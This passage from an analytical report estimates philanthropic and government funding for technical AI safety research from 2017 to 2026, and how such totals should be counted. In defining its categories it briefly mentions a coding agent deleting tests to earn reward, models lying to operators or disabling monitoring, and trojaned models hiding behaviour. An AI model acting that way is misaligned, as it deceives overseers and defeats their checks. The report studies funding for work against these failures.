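Adding the two tables together would count the same money twice, because ARIA's spending comes out of its commitments. Neither table includes the UK government's Alignment Project, which is a separate fund. The spending table also excludes the £22 million for cybersecurity, which ARIA awarded after the accounts closed. If the eight projects run from autumn 2026 to the end of 2027, they alone would cost about £1.5 million a month, more than the whole research area did in 2025–26. ARIA published its last two sets of accounts in July, so the first official figure for that spending should appear in mid-2027.

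## How much have philanthropic donors given to technical AI safety?

Private donors committed roughly $420 million to $740 million to technical AI safety from 2017 to 2025, about two-fifths of it in 2025. They committed at least another $240 million in 2026.

The totals are uncertain even though donors, unlike IARPA, don't keep the amounts secret. Some grants mix technical research with policy work, training or general running costs, and two or three funders sometimes report the same dollar. The totals also count commitments, so they include money for research that hasn't been done yet.

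### Two early estimates

People often cite two figures for the field's early years, about $9 million in 2017 and about $40 million in 2019. The first is what organizations, including companies, expected to spend, and the second is an average of what donors promised, so the two figures don't show that funding more than quadrupled in two years.

The $9 million comes from Farquhar's *Changes in Funding in the AI Safety Field* (2017), published by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). Farquhar added up the budgets of organizations that were explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. He left out computer scientists who worked on verification or transparency for other reasons, which would exclude most of the work DARPA was about to fund in XAI. He made the forecast in February 2017 and called it a very loose guess.

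Technical research accounted for $5.66 million of the $9 million total. Of that, $2.10 million was Farquhar's estimate of what companies such as Google DeepMind would spend on their own safety researchers, at $300,000 per researcher. The other $3.56 million was for nonprofits and universities, and is the best early figure for donor-funded technical work. The rest was mostly for strategy and public outreach. One of Farquhar's charts shows a forecast total of $10.5 million, partly because he added $1 million there for a group that teaches rationality.

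Farquhar tried to count money when organizations spent it. Counting it when donors committed it gives a much larger figure for 2017. That year Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, awarded $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), according to the online *Timeline of AI safety*. Together, those two grants are almost four times Farquhar's total for the whole field.

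The 2019 figure comes from *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), published by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. The article averages Open Philanthropy's grants over 2017 to 2019, because many of them run for three years or more and the yearly totals vary. It then adds a share of the $30 million a year that its author guessed smaller donors gave to long-term causes and community building. The $40 million covers all work on risks from AI, including policy.

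Most of that average probably comes from two grants, the $30 million for OpenAI and the $55 million that Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University in January 2019 to set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy think tank. Over three years, they come to $28 million a year, which would leave about $12 million a year for everything else. If half of that went to technical research, the same share as in Farquhar's forecast excluding company spending, donors were committing about $6 million a year to technical research, apart from the OpenAI grant.

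McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2025) cites an estimate from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* that spending on AI risk in 2020 was $10 million to $50 million. McAleese also used guesses about team size and pay to estimate that four AI companies were together spending $32 million a year on their own safety teams around 2023, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The totals below exclude this company spending because it is not philanthropy, but any estimate that includes it will be much larger.

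### Open Philanthropy's uneven years

McAleese counted about $336 million in AI safety grants from Open Philanthropy, 12 percent of its total giving. Campos and Schiff give nearly the same figure, $330 million by 2023, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. Both totals include policy work.

The average AI safety grant in McAleese's count was $1.67 million, more than six times the median of $257,000, so a few large grants must account for most of the money. One of them, an $11 million grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, counts entirely toward the 2021 total, although it pays for five years of work at $2.2 million a year. Smaller regular programs varied less in dollar terms. Open Philanthropy lists $2.3 million each for the 2019 and 2020 classes of its *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, $1.0 million for 2021 and $1.8 million for 2022.

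The large OpenAI grant is hard to classify because Open Philanthropy gave it as general support to an organization that was building advanced AI and also had a safety team. According to Campos and Schiff, critics say the money helped OpenAI speed up AI progress and so increased the risk. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant gave Open Philanthropy some say in the company's approach to safety. It is unclear from either argument how much of the money paid for safety research, so the low estimate for 2017 leaves the grant out and the high estimate includes all of it.

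In 2022, three awards dominated Open Philanthropy's AI grants:

- $14.5 million for a group of projects on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) that used deep learning
- $13.3 million to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for research on AI trends and their impacts
- $10.7 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory that works on technical safety

These grants total $38.4 million. The MIT grant may not count as technical safety funding, because it supports research on how fast AI is advancing, not on how to make it safe. The next largest technical award, $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety, was much smaller.

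### Barnes's count for 2024

Barnes (2024), in *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, argued that Open Philanthropy had nearly stopped funding direct technical work. He took the grants it listed under risks from advanced AI, removed those for policy, and sorted the rest by subject, usually from their titles alone. He warned that his sorting contained errors.

He found $28 million in technical grants for 2024 as of about the end of October. Evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI models can do, made up 68 percent, or $19 million. That left about $9 million for everything else, including interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and robustness. Scaled up to a full year, the $9 million comes to $10.8 million.

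| Open Philanthropy's technical grants, without evaluations | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 62.1 |
| 2023 | 43.4 |
| 2024, projected | 10.8 |

The fall from 2022 to 2024 was 83 percent, which Barnes rounded to about 80. He worried that people would learn from evaluations when dangerous systems had arrived, but that this wouldn't stop anyone from building them.

An Open Philanthropy grantmaker agreed with much of this in the comments but said the count was incomplete, because two months of the year remained and the website didn't yet list every approved grant. The grantmaker also argued that evaluations could make systems safer indirectly, since people who see what a model can do may put more effort into safeguards. Another commenter pointed out that the count left out a separate program through which Open Philanthropy paid for much of the training of new safety researchers.

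The first objection mattered more than the grantmaker suggested when he called $28 million a modest underestimate. Berger (2025), Open Philanthropy's chief executive, reported in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that the organization had committed roughly $50 million to technical safety research in 2024. A year later the organization put the figure at $46 million. About $25 million went to benchmarks, which leaves $21 million to $25 million for other technical work, roughly twice Barnes's projection. On those figures, the fall since 2022 was 60 to 66 percent.

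The starting point also needs a correction, because Barnes's total for 2022 seems to include the MIT grant. The other AI grants that Open Philanthropy listed for that year add up to only about $59 million, even with every policy grant included. Without the MIT grant, the fall is about half. Removing the other two large 2022 awards as well would leave $23.7 million and no clear fall, but they belong in the total because both paid for technical research. The size of the decline still depends on three grants made in a single year.

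Barnes was still right about the direction. Berger called the rate of spending in 2024 "too slow" and wrote that Open Philanthropy, which was not short of money, was trying to catch up. He blamed trouble hiring senior staff and disappointment with the results of earlier technical grants, and thought his organization had been slow to see how better AI models were making technical research more useful. Favaloro, who took over the technical portfolio in late 2024, also cited a shortage of grantmakers, but added that his team had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund.

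### The 2025 request for proposals

In early 2025, Open Philanthropy invited applications for technical AI safety grants. *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP* offered roughly $40 million over five months for work in 21 research areas, with much more available if the applications were good enough. The organization described the call as partly an experiment to find out how much demand there was.

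Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that its technical safety giving more than tripled, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million across more than 200 grants in 2025. The letter attributes part of the increase to the request for proposals. The 2025 total is two and a half times Barnes's figure for 2022, so the low point he identified was brief.

Coefficient Giving also publishes a much larger total for similar work. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) adds information security and "fieldbuilding", which means training people and supporting the organizations that bring them into the field. In millions of dollars:

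| Year | Technical AI safety | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 46 | 168 |
| 2025 | 157 | 351 |
| 2026 | not yet published | over 1,000 (forecast) |

The wider total for 2024 was 3.7 times as large as the total for technical grants. Technical grants then grew faster than the rest, from 27 percent of the wider total in 2024 to 45 percent in 2025.

Coefficient Giving warned in its March 2026 letter that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. But it committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in the whole of 2025, and said it was on track to pass $1 billion for the year. It had shortened its grant investigations, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who proposes it. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for him to start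 an institute that brings leading mathematicians into AI safety.

Most of Coefficient Giving's grants over $20 million for catastrophic risks date from 2026, so single awards distort that year's total more than any earlier year's. The largest is $160 million for Resolution, a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving that will do alignment research. Redwood Research got more than $70 million for two years, or about $35 million a year. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, got $68 million for three years, but the estimates here exclude it because its work is mostly measurement and economics.

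There is no total yet for technical funding in 2026. Grants to Resolution, Redwood and Tsimerman's institute add up to $240 million, which is a reasonable minimum. If technical work makes up 45 percent of all AI safety funding, as it did in 2025, then a $1 billion total would include about $450 million for technical work. The figure could be higher, because the very large grants may have raised the technical share.

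### The other donors

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has been the second-largest donor for most of the period. Its main funder is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic. McAleese counted $53 million in AI safety grants since 2019, of which $30 million came in 2023, so the fund gave at most $23 million in its first four years. It gave about $35 million in 89 grants in 2025 and planned to give $20 million to $40 million in 2026. Its recipients include policy groups such as the Campaign for Responsible AI, so the low estimates include only half of its money as technical funding. That share is a guess.

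The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), run by EA Funds, supports individuals and very small projects. Its median AI safety grant was $25,000, a tenth of Open Philanthropy's. McAleese estimated that $4.3 million of the $6.67 million the fund granted in 2023 went to AI safety. The fund expected to give somewhat more in 2024, but it now seems to give about $3 million a year. EA Funds has since started another fund for technical safety and AI governance (*EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*).

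The FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was another large donor for a few months in 2022. It opened in February, and McAleese estimated that by August it had awarded about $32 million to AI safety projects, including $5 million to Ought for Elicit, an AI research assistant. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and the fund closed. Recipients had to return many of the donations made after 11 August, and FTX may never have paid some of the earlier ones, so McAleese warned that $32 million could be too high. The fund is not included in the low estimate for 2022.

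The loss of expected money was larger, potentially hundreds of millions of dollars a year for long-term causes including AI safety, according to *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (2023). At the time, the LTFF was short by about $450,000 a month. SFF's larger grants in 2023 made up some of the difference.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has received far more than it has granted to technical researchers. Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015. Farquhar counted $1.2 million of university work in 2016 and $1.5 million in 2017, and FLI's grants from Musk's money paid for most of it. In 2021 FLI received a cryptocurrency donation worth $665 million, twice everything Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety by 2023. McAleese left this gift out of his yearly totals. The yearly table below omits it as well, because FLI also spends money on policy and public campaigns,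 and the gift pays for research only when FLI grants it to researchers.

In 2021 MIRI received $15.6 million from an anonymous cryptocurrency donor and $4 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Both gifts count in full because MIRI does its own research.

Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy people on where to give. It expected to advise on more than $10 million in 2023, and a staff member said it directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure. The running total on its website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. Longview's money also goes to governance work and to research on the possible welfare of AI systems.

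Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, is a smaller funder, but its grants are easier to classify. In 2025 it made 27 grants, totaling about $10 million, for academic research on AI safety. It may give about $20 million in 2026.

Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, gave about $30 million in 2025 and planned to give $100 million in 2026. It focuses on AI misuse, the welfare of AI systems, and cooperation between advanced ones. Some of the money goes to technical research, but probably well under half.

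### Pledges and the new money from AI

Large donation announcements are a poor guide to what researchers receive. Musk, Peter Thiel, Sam Altman and others pledged $1 billion to OpenAI when it started in 2015, but its nonprofit received less than a seventh of that. Campos and Schiff describe the full $1 billion as donated.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds a large stake in OpenAI, is now the most important example. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", with no payment schedule, but it gave nothing to AI safety that year. By the summer of 2026 it had announced grants of $130 million, and it planned to give $1 billion across all its causes in 2026. Its resilience work covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI's effects on young people, and the safety of AI models. The high estimate for 2026 includes $33 million from the foundation, which is what model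 safety would receive if it got a quarter of the $130 million, and the low estimate includes nothing from it.

Companies also pledged money for AI safety research in late 2023. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced $10 million, and OpenAI separately announced another $10 million in grants. Both would pay outside researchers, so they resemble philanthropy more than the companies' in-house teams do. The table excludes them because the money comes from businesses with a direct interest in the results and the figures are only announced amounts.

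Coefficient Giving expects a surge of new donors but says it can't tell how much money will arrive or when. In its March letter, it attributes the likely surge to the AI boom, which has made many people at AI companies rich. It made some of its large grants this year partly to prepare, because an organization that grows now can use more money later. If the surge comes, Coefficient Giving's share of the total will probably fall, and the money will be harder to trace, since individuals can give through donor-advised funds or pay researchers directly.

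### Regranted money

The same dollar can pass through several funders before it reaches a researcher. Each funder can truthfully report giving it away, so adding up the amounts they report overstates the total.

The LTFF is the best-documented case of double counting. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave it $3.1 million, and the fund made grants worth $6.67 million. Adding the two amounts gives $9.8 million, 46 percent more than the fund awarded. McAleese avoided the problem by removing Open Philanthropy's grants to the LTFF from Open Philanthropy's total and counting the money only when the LTFF granted it.

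Adding recipients' announcements to donors' totals could also count the same money twice. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announced commitments that FAR.AI, a nonprofit research laboratory, had secured in 2025. The principal supporters include Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF and CSET, so most of the $30 million is probably already in the donors' own totals. CSET's contribution might already be counted twice, once in its grant to FAR.AI and once in Open Philanthropy's earlier grant to CSET.

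Gifts made on another funder's advice are harder to correct for. When Longview recommends a gift and a donor makes it, both may report it. Coefficient Giving also directs other donors' money. Berger explained in 2025 that its public database generally left this money out, to avoid taking credit for other people's giving. Counts based on the database, such as Barnes's, therefore omit grants that Coefficient Giving may include in its annual letter. Adding the letter's total to another donor's report may count a gift twice.

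The table leaves out Lightcone Commons, which started in 2026 and expects to distribute about $20 million, because its first money came from Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and the LTFF, among others. The totals already include all three, with Tallinn listed under SFF and Moskovitz under Coefficient Giving. The table also leaves out Manifund, a website through which donors and appointed regrantors gave about $6 million in 2025.

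### Yearly totals, 2017 to 2026

The table lists commitments in millions of dollars, by the calendar year of the award. For Open Philanthropy, it counts only technical grants, not security or fieldbuilding. The low estimates include half of the SFF and LTFF money and nothing from Longview or Macroscopic. The high estimates include everything these four gave to AI safety, because nobody has published a split between technical and other work. The estimate for SFF in 2024 repeats its 2023 figure. The table excludes programs that governments and donors fund together, such as the UK-led Alignment Project, which launched with over £15 million, according to *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*.

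| Year | Low | High | Main reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 4 | 35 | The $30 million grant to OpenAI |
| 2018 | 6 | 12 | Share of a three-year average that was technical |
| 2019 | 6 | 12 | The same |
| 2020 | 5 | 25 | Half of Ord's range for all AI risk work |
| 2021 | 32 | 57 | Four known gifts, then 2020's high figure for everyone else |
| 2022 | 52 | 101 | FTX Future Fund; MIT grant |
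| 2023 | 61 | 90 | Policy share of SFF's grants; Longview |
| 2024 | 64 | 115 | Longview; policy share of SFF's grants |
| 2025 | 186 | 295 | Longview and Macroscopic |
| 2026 | 240 | 993 | Three announced grants, or donors' plans for the full year |
| Total | 656 | 1,735 | |

The figures for 2018 to 2020 are the weakest. They come from two broad estimates for all work on AI risk and an assumption that half of it was technical. A sorted list of Open Philanthropy's grants for those years could easily change them by several million dollars. This uncertainty has little effect on the overall total, because the three years together come to less than $50 million even at the high end.

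The figures for 2022 to 2025 are much firmer because Open Philanthropy's own numbers make up more than half of the low estimate every year. The true totals are probably nearer the low end, because Longview's clients may give to projects that other donors also report, and much of the money from Longview and Macroscopic goes to non-technical work. Those two account for $90 million of the $109 million gap between the low and high estimates in 2025.

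The high figure for 2026 consists largely of plans, including the $450 million estimate for Coefficient Giving and $350 million for Longview, which assumes that the second half of the year matched the first. The low figure is certainly too low, since it includes only three of the many technical grants Coefficient Giving has made this year. Both figures probably exceed what researchers will spend in 2026, because the year's largest grants pay for work that will continue into 2027 and 2028.

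## Which programs and grants belong in the same total?

The agencies' totals and the donors' totals cover different kinds of work. DARPA's $250 million to $431 million includes research on image classifiers and drones, while much of the donors' money comes from people worried about far more advanced AI. Comparing the totals requires a rule about what to include, and the choice of rule can change an agency's total more than the uncertainty about its programs' costs. The three counts below are ordered from the strictest rule to the most inclusive.

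### The three counts

The narrow count includes only research on AI systems that act against the intentions of the people who build or use them. For example, a company might train a coding agent by rewarding it whenever a program passes its tests, and the agent might learn to delete the tests. Research on preventing, detecting or containing that behavior goes in the narrow count. This count is useful to anyone who thinks the main danger comes from capable systems with the wrong goals, because it shows who funds work on that problem without mixing in other research.

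The middle count adds explainability, robustness, trojan detection and verification of AI systems, so it covers ordinary mistakes, such as a car reading a taped stop sign as a speed limit sign, as well as systems that pursue the wrong goal. Someone deciding whether to rely on an AI system needs to know about both kinds of failure. The US National Science Foundation's 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, lists both "overt blunders like prediction errors and system crashes" and "competently achieving unintended objectives" as unsafe behavior.

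The broad count adds work that uses AI to secure or verify other software and hardware. For example, an AI agent might write a proof that a phone's video player never touches memory it shouldn't. The proof gives people confidence in the video player, not in the agent. The reason to include such work is that a misbehaving AI system, or a person misusing one, could do a lot of damage by breaking into computers, and more secure computers limit that damage. But the same argument applies to most cybersecurity research, much of which would go on even if nobody worried about AI.

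### Are explainability and robustness AI safety?

The middle count can be called "AI safety" only if research like XAI and GARD can. Some academic reviews of the field support using the term this broadly. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) describes AI safety as "an organic evolution of traditional technological safety research" and includes work on robust classification and on defenses against deceptive inputs. On this view, making a classifier hard to fool is safety engineering, like making a bridge hard to knock down.

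The field's early agenda also supports including DARPA's Assured Autonomy program in the total. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), the influential paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* set out five technical problems, including robustness to distributional shift, meaning conditions that differ from the training data. Assured Autonomy addressed this problem.

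The methods overlap too. NSF paid a Princeton team to build a supervisor that monitors robots and self-driving cars and intervenes when needed. ARIA's original plan for Safeguarded AI included nearly the same design for much more powerful systems, with a verifier that hands control to a simple backup whenever an action might be unsafe.

Some researchers also have ties to both public and philanthropic funders. Zico Kolter, who heads Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department, has a grant from the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences (2025) and advises the British government's fund for alignment research. Kellin Pelrine of FAR.AI, a donor-supported laboratory, works on a misinformation project that the Canadian government funds through CIFAR, a research charity. These two examples don't show how common such ties are.

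DARPA now groups these topics together. Its *AI Forge* (2026) announced a program, developed with NSF, that covers interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. The control work includes laying the groundwork for "maintaining meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems". That aim belongs in the narrow count, but the same program also includes work on resisting deliberate attacks.

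The rules that funders and analysts set for their own lists support the case against a shared total. In *Our priority research areas*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gives two questions for its alignment grants. One is how to prevent AI systems from doing things that endanger collective security, "even when they may attempt to carry out such actions". The other is how to design systems that don't attempt them. A tool that shows why a model labeled a photograph "missile launcher" doesn't address either question. Farquhar's 2017 count of AI safety spending similarly left out computer scientists who worked on verification or transparency for reasons other than AI safety.

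DARPA's justification for AI Forge also supports this side somewhat. The agency argues that private companies neglect many national security problems with AI because these problems "lack immediate commercial applications". If military needs are that specialized, research designed around them might not help much with the risks that worry donors.

The military objection on its own seems weak, because a method for finding a hidden rule in a model works the same way whoever runs it. The objection about the type of system is stronger. TrojAI tested mostly small models, and one of its two successful methods held up much better than the other as models grew. So research on small systems partly carries over, but it is hard to know how much without looking at each method.

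The total depends on whether research is sorted by motive, by method or by the system it studies. If it is sorted by motive, two teams could write the same paper and only one would count, depending on what they said in the introduction. Sorting by system would require examining every project, which the public records don't allow for DARPA or IARPA. Sorting by method is the most practical, because agencies describe their methods more fully than anything else, and it leads to the middle count. The narrow count is still the right one for a reader who wants to know how much work addresses AI systems with the wrong goals.

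### Five hard cases

DARPA's explainability program, XAI, cost an estimated $73 million to $85 million and goes in the middle count. Interpretability research could in principle reveal that a model is pursuing a hidden goal, so there is some case for putting part of XAI in the narrow count. But DARPA mainly tested whether explanations helped users, and a team looking for deceptive models would have run different experiments.

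IARPA's TrojAI program is harder to place because it almost fits the wording of the narrow count. A model with a trojan does act against its users' intentions, but somebody trained it to do so. The problem is sabotage, and the standard remedy of checking where a model came from would not help against a model that developed a bad goal without any attacker. TrojAI therefore belongs in the middle count.

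The program's last stage, on large language models, comes closer to fitting the narrow count, because a model that an experimenter has trained to hide its behavior is a reasonable stand-in for one that learned to hide it on its own. A reader who finds this convincing can move the whole program into the agencies' narrow count, which adds between $14 million and $70 million. That would be a big change, since none of DARPA's six programs belongs there.

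**ARIA's software proofs.** Safeguarded AI moved from one count to another partway through. The original plan was to prove properties of an AI system that controls, say, a power grid. That is verification of an AI system, so it belongs in the middle count. ARIA had spent at most £16.9 million on the programme by March 2026, nearly all of it on the original plan or on tools begun under it. Some of that spending might qualify for the narrow count, because the gatekeeper was supposed to work even if the AI tried to cheat.

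The £22 million that ARIA has since awarded for cybersecurity belongs mostly in the broad count. Ammann, the programme's director, now says it targets "secure software and hardware, and critical cyber-physical infrastructure". She also argues that AI agents write software much faster than people can check it. By that argument, a proof about AI-written code is a check on the AI, so the work would belong in the middle count.

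A useful test is whether a team wants the proof because an AI wrote the code or because attackers will try to break it. The team working on Android phones wants it because of attackers. The teams working on containing AI agents want it because of the AI, and their projects should go in the middle count once ARIA's contract data show what each costs.

The £18 million that ARIA moved into Tooling can't be split this way, because the same proof software would serve both purposes. Ammann wants it to represent neural networks as well as ordinary programs, since a proof about a grid controlled by a neural network has to refer to the network. The cautious choice is to put the money in the broad count, though some of it may belong in the middle one.

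If the broad count includes ARIA's software proofs, it has to include DARPA's comparable work too. DARPA's broad total would then include HACCS, its botnet-hunting program, so it is larger than the total for the six programs. Finding out how much larger would require another search of the budget books.

**Donor-funded evaluations** vary too much to all go in the same count. A test of whether a model lies to its operators or tries to disable its monitoring goes in the narrow count. A benchmark of how well a model completes office tasks measures ability, which on its own gives little reason to trust the model, so it is left out of that count.

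DARPA's total includes AIQ, a program that studies how to measure what AI systems can do. The benchmarks that donors fund also measure this, so counting AIQ without them would tilt the comparison in DARPA's favor. The middle count therefore includes both. Including the benchmarks matters most for 2024, when they made up more than half of Open Philanthropy's technical grants.

**Training new researchers.** Donors list training grants separately, but agencies mostly don't. TrojAI's planned budget, for example, covered graduate students and postdocs, and that money appears as research. A fair comparison classifies training grants by what the trainee does, so a fellowship that pays a doctoral student to study deception in language models counts as research on deception. Courses, conferences and career advice go in none of the three counts because no one could find the matching spending inside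 DARPA's programs.

| Case | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| XAI | No | Yes | Yes |
| TrojAI | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguarded AI, spending to March 2026 | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguarded AI, cybersecurity awards | Perhaps the projects on AI agents | Only the projects on AI agents | Yes |
| Tests for deception or sabotage by a model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other benchmarks | No | Yes | Yes |
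| Pay for trainees who do research | Depends on the topic | Depends on the topic | Depends on the topic |
| Courses, events and career advice | No | No | No |

### How others have drawn the line

In *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, Barnes sorted Open Philanthropy's grants into "direct" and "investment", a division that doesn't match the counts used here. Direct grants paid for research meant to improve safety now, and he put interpretability, control, robustness, value alignment and theory in this group. Investment grants paid for work whose benefit would come later, such as training, forecasting and evaluation. His direct group therefore mixes narrow-count and middle-count work, and it leaves out tests for deception, which are in the narrow count here. By his definition, direct work got at most $9 million in 2024.

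Open Philanthropy's total for 2024 varies about eightfold depending on which grants are counted. By its own later figures, the total is about $21 million without benchmarks and $168 million with benchmarks, security, training and support for organizations in the field.

Figures can also lose their definitions as people repeat them. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) gives $46 million in 2023 as its example of philanthropic funding for AI safety. Barnes found $43.4 million for that year, excluding evaluations, while Coefficient Giving's own $46 million is for 2024. The two $46 million figures may be unrelated, so anyone who compares them and concludes that giving was flat could easily be wrong.

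Some comparisons between governments don't measure how much they spend. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an assessment of AI governance, includes a criterion for whether a government has set up dedicated funding for AI safety research. A government that spends $1 million a year could do as well on that criterion as one that spends $100 million. This approach avoids the problems of definition discussed here, but it can't show whether public money has kept up with private money.

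Budget offices sort defense research by how close it is to use, not by whether it concerns safety, so anyone totaling AI safety spending has to read the program descriptions.

NSF's rules for its safety grants are more useful because they can be applied to DARPA's programs. NSF excluded proposals that improve safety mainly as a side effect of better accuracy, and also said that "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries is not in scope". Applying the second exclusion to DARPA's six programs would remove GARD and SABER and reduce the total from $250–431 million to $204–280 million. It would also remove TrojAI from IARPA's total, leaving only BENGAL, estimated at $3–22 million.

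NSF may only have wanted to keep these grants apart from its cybersecurity research, since it later joined DARPA in AI Forge, where adversarial robustness is one of the three areas. *Mind the Gap!* treats AI security as a field related to AI safety, while *AI Safety for Everyone* counts defenses against attack as part of AI safety. The middle count uses the wider definition because it makes little difference to an operator whether a model fails because of fog or because of a sticker placed by an enemy.

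In October 2026 the British government promised AISI an additional £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. AISI tests leading models before release, so the rule for evaluations would put at least part of that money in the middle count. But AISI isn't one of the three agencies, and the money funds an institution rather than a research program, much like a donor's grant for general running costs. It belongs in a wider study of public spending on AI safety, where it would make a large difference.

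### Money that is both public and private

Governments and donors jointly fund some programs, and each partner can report the whole program as its own achievement. Two of these programs are large enough that the totals need a rule for counting them.

NSF opened the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program in February 2023 with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The planned budget was $20 million, half in fiscal 2023 and half in fiscal 2024. Each round could fund up to five projects of up to $800,000 and four of up to $1.5 million, for a maximum of $10 million. NSF ran the review and chose the winners. The donors could watch the process and read the reviews, but their staff couldn't take part in any proposal.

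According to *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, NSF's call for proposals followed a year of negotiation and was broad, covering both transparency and anomaly detection. NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects, slightly more than it had planned for one year, so this was probably the first of the two rounds. The awards were broad too, with only two mainly about generative AI and the others on topics such as self-driving cars, power grids and robots that learn by trial and error.

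Open Philanthropy gave NSF $5 million for the program and filed the grant under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", though much of the research closely resembles DARPA's Assured Autonomy. The program therefore clearly belongs in the middle count, and the grant suggests that donors' interests extend beyond advanced AI.

The Alignment Project is closer to the narrow count. AISI runs it with money from governments, companies, charities and investors. The fund began in July 2025 with over £15 million. In February 2026, UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced another £12 million and the fund's first 60 grants, chosen from more than 800 applications. One grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, for an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

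UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* gives the latest figure, over £27 million awarded to over 60 projects. The British government had promised a second round for summer 2026, but AISI now considers a similar program unlikely this year, so £27 million should remain the right total for a while.

That total is hard to divide because most of the partners haven't published their shares. The largest known share is OpenAI's grant, which the company put at $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. OpenAI also stated that the money doesn't influence which projects AISI selects. Renaissance Philanthropy helps administer the grant and is also listed as a backer, so adding up both partners' contributions might count the same £5.6 million twice.

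The Canadian share is small and is probably public money passed on by a charity. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four projects that will each receive $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. The total is $660,000 for one year or $1.32 million for two, and neither matches the $1 million in the headline. If these are Canadian dollars, $1 million is about half a million pounds. CIFAR is a charity, but its AI safety program works for the Canadian government's AI safety institute, and a federal department pays for other projects in the program.

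At the launch, Amazon's cloud business offered up to £5 million in computing credits rather than money, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. It is unclear whether the £15 million included these credits. Private funders also offered venture capital, which they expect to earn back.

A workable rule is to credit each sum to its original funder, even if someone else chose the projects. The comparison is about who pays, and a rule based on who decides would count all $20 million of NSF's program as public, even though $5 million of it also appears in Open Philanthropy's grant list. The totals should include only cash grants, with computing credits and investments listed separately. Company money stays out of both totals, as it did in the estimate of donors' giving. Where partners haven't published their shares, the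 unattributed amount goes in a separate column until they do.

| Joint fund | Total | Public | Philanthropic | Company | Not divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, as planned ($ million) | 20 | 15 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Alignment Project ($1.33 to the pound, $ million) | 35.9 | about 0.7 | — | 7.5 | about 27.7 |

The NSF split assumes that the program spent its full budget and that Open Philanthropy's $5 million was the only private money. Good Ventures funds many of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends, so the two partners probably made a single joint contribution. Barnes drew his totals from the same grant list, so the donors' total probably already includes the $5 million. Only the other $15 million would be new, and it is NSF's money, not DARPA's, IARPA's or ARIA's.

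The best check for the Alignment Project is to add its undivided $27.7 million first to the philanthropic total and then to the public one. It would raise the donors' minimum of $240 million for 2026 by 12 percent. On the public side, it would exceed the roughly $22 million that ARIA had spent on Safeguarded AI by March 2026, and it could easily become the largest item in the governments' narrow count. ARIA also backs the fund, so its own accounts may already include any contribution it made.

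## How has the balance shifted since 2017?

From 2018 to 2020, US agencies had more money for AI assurance than donors gave to technical AI safety. Donors have been ahead since 2022. In 2025, DARPA, IARPA and ARIA had $44 million to $81 million between them, and donors committed $186 million to $295 million. For 2017 and 2021, the estimates are too wide to show which total was larger.

These totals use the middle count, so they include work such as explainability and robustness. The narrow count moves the balance toward donors, and the broad count mostly moves it toward the agencies.

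### Putting the figures in the same units

ARIA reports its figures in pounds, which this report converts at $1.33 for every year, although the pound was weaker for part of the period. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*, an entry in an online collection of grant records, gives a January 2025 grant of £845,790 as about $1,037,061, or $1.23 to the pound. At that rate, ARIA's 2025 figure would fall from $15.3 million to $14.1 million, a small difference compared with the uncertainty about DARPA's spending.

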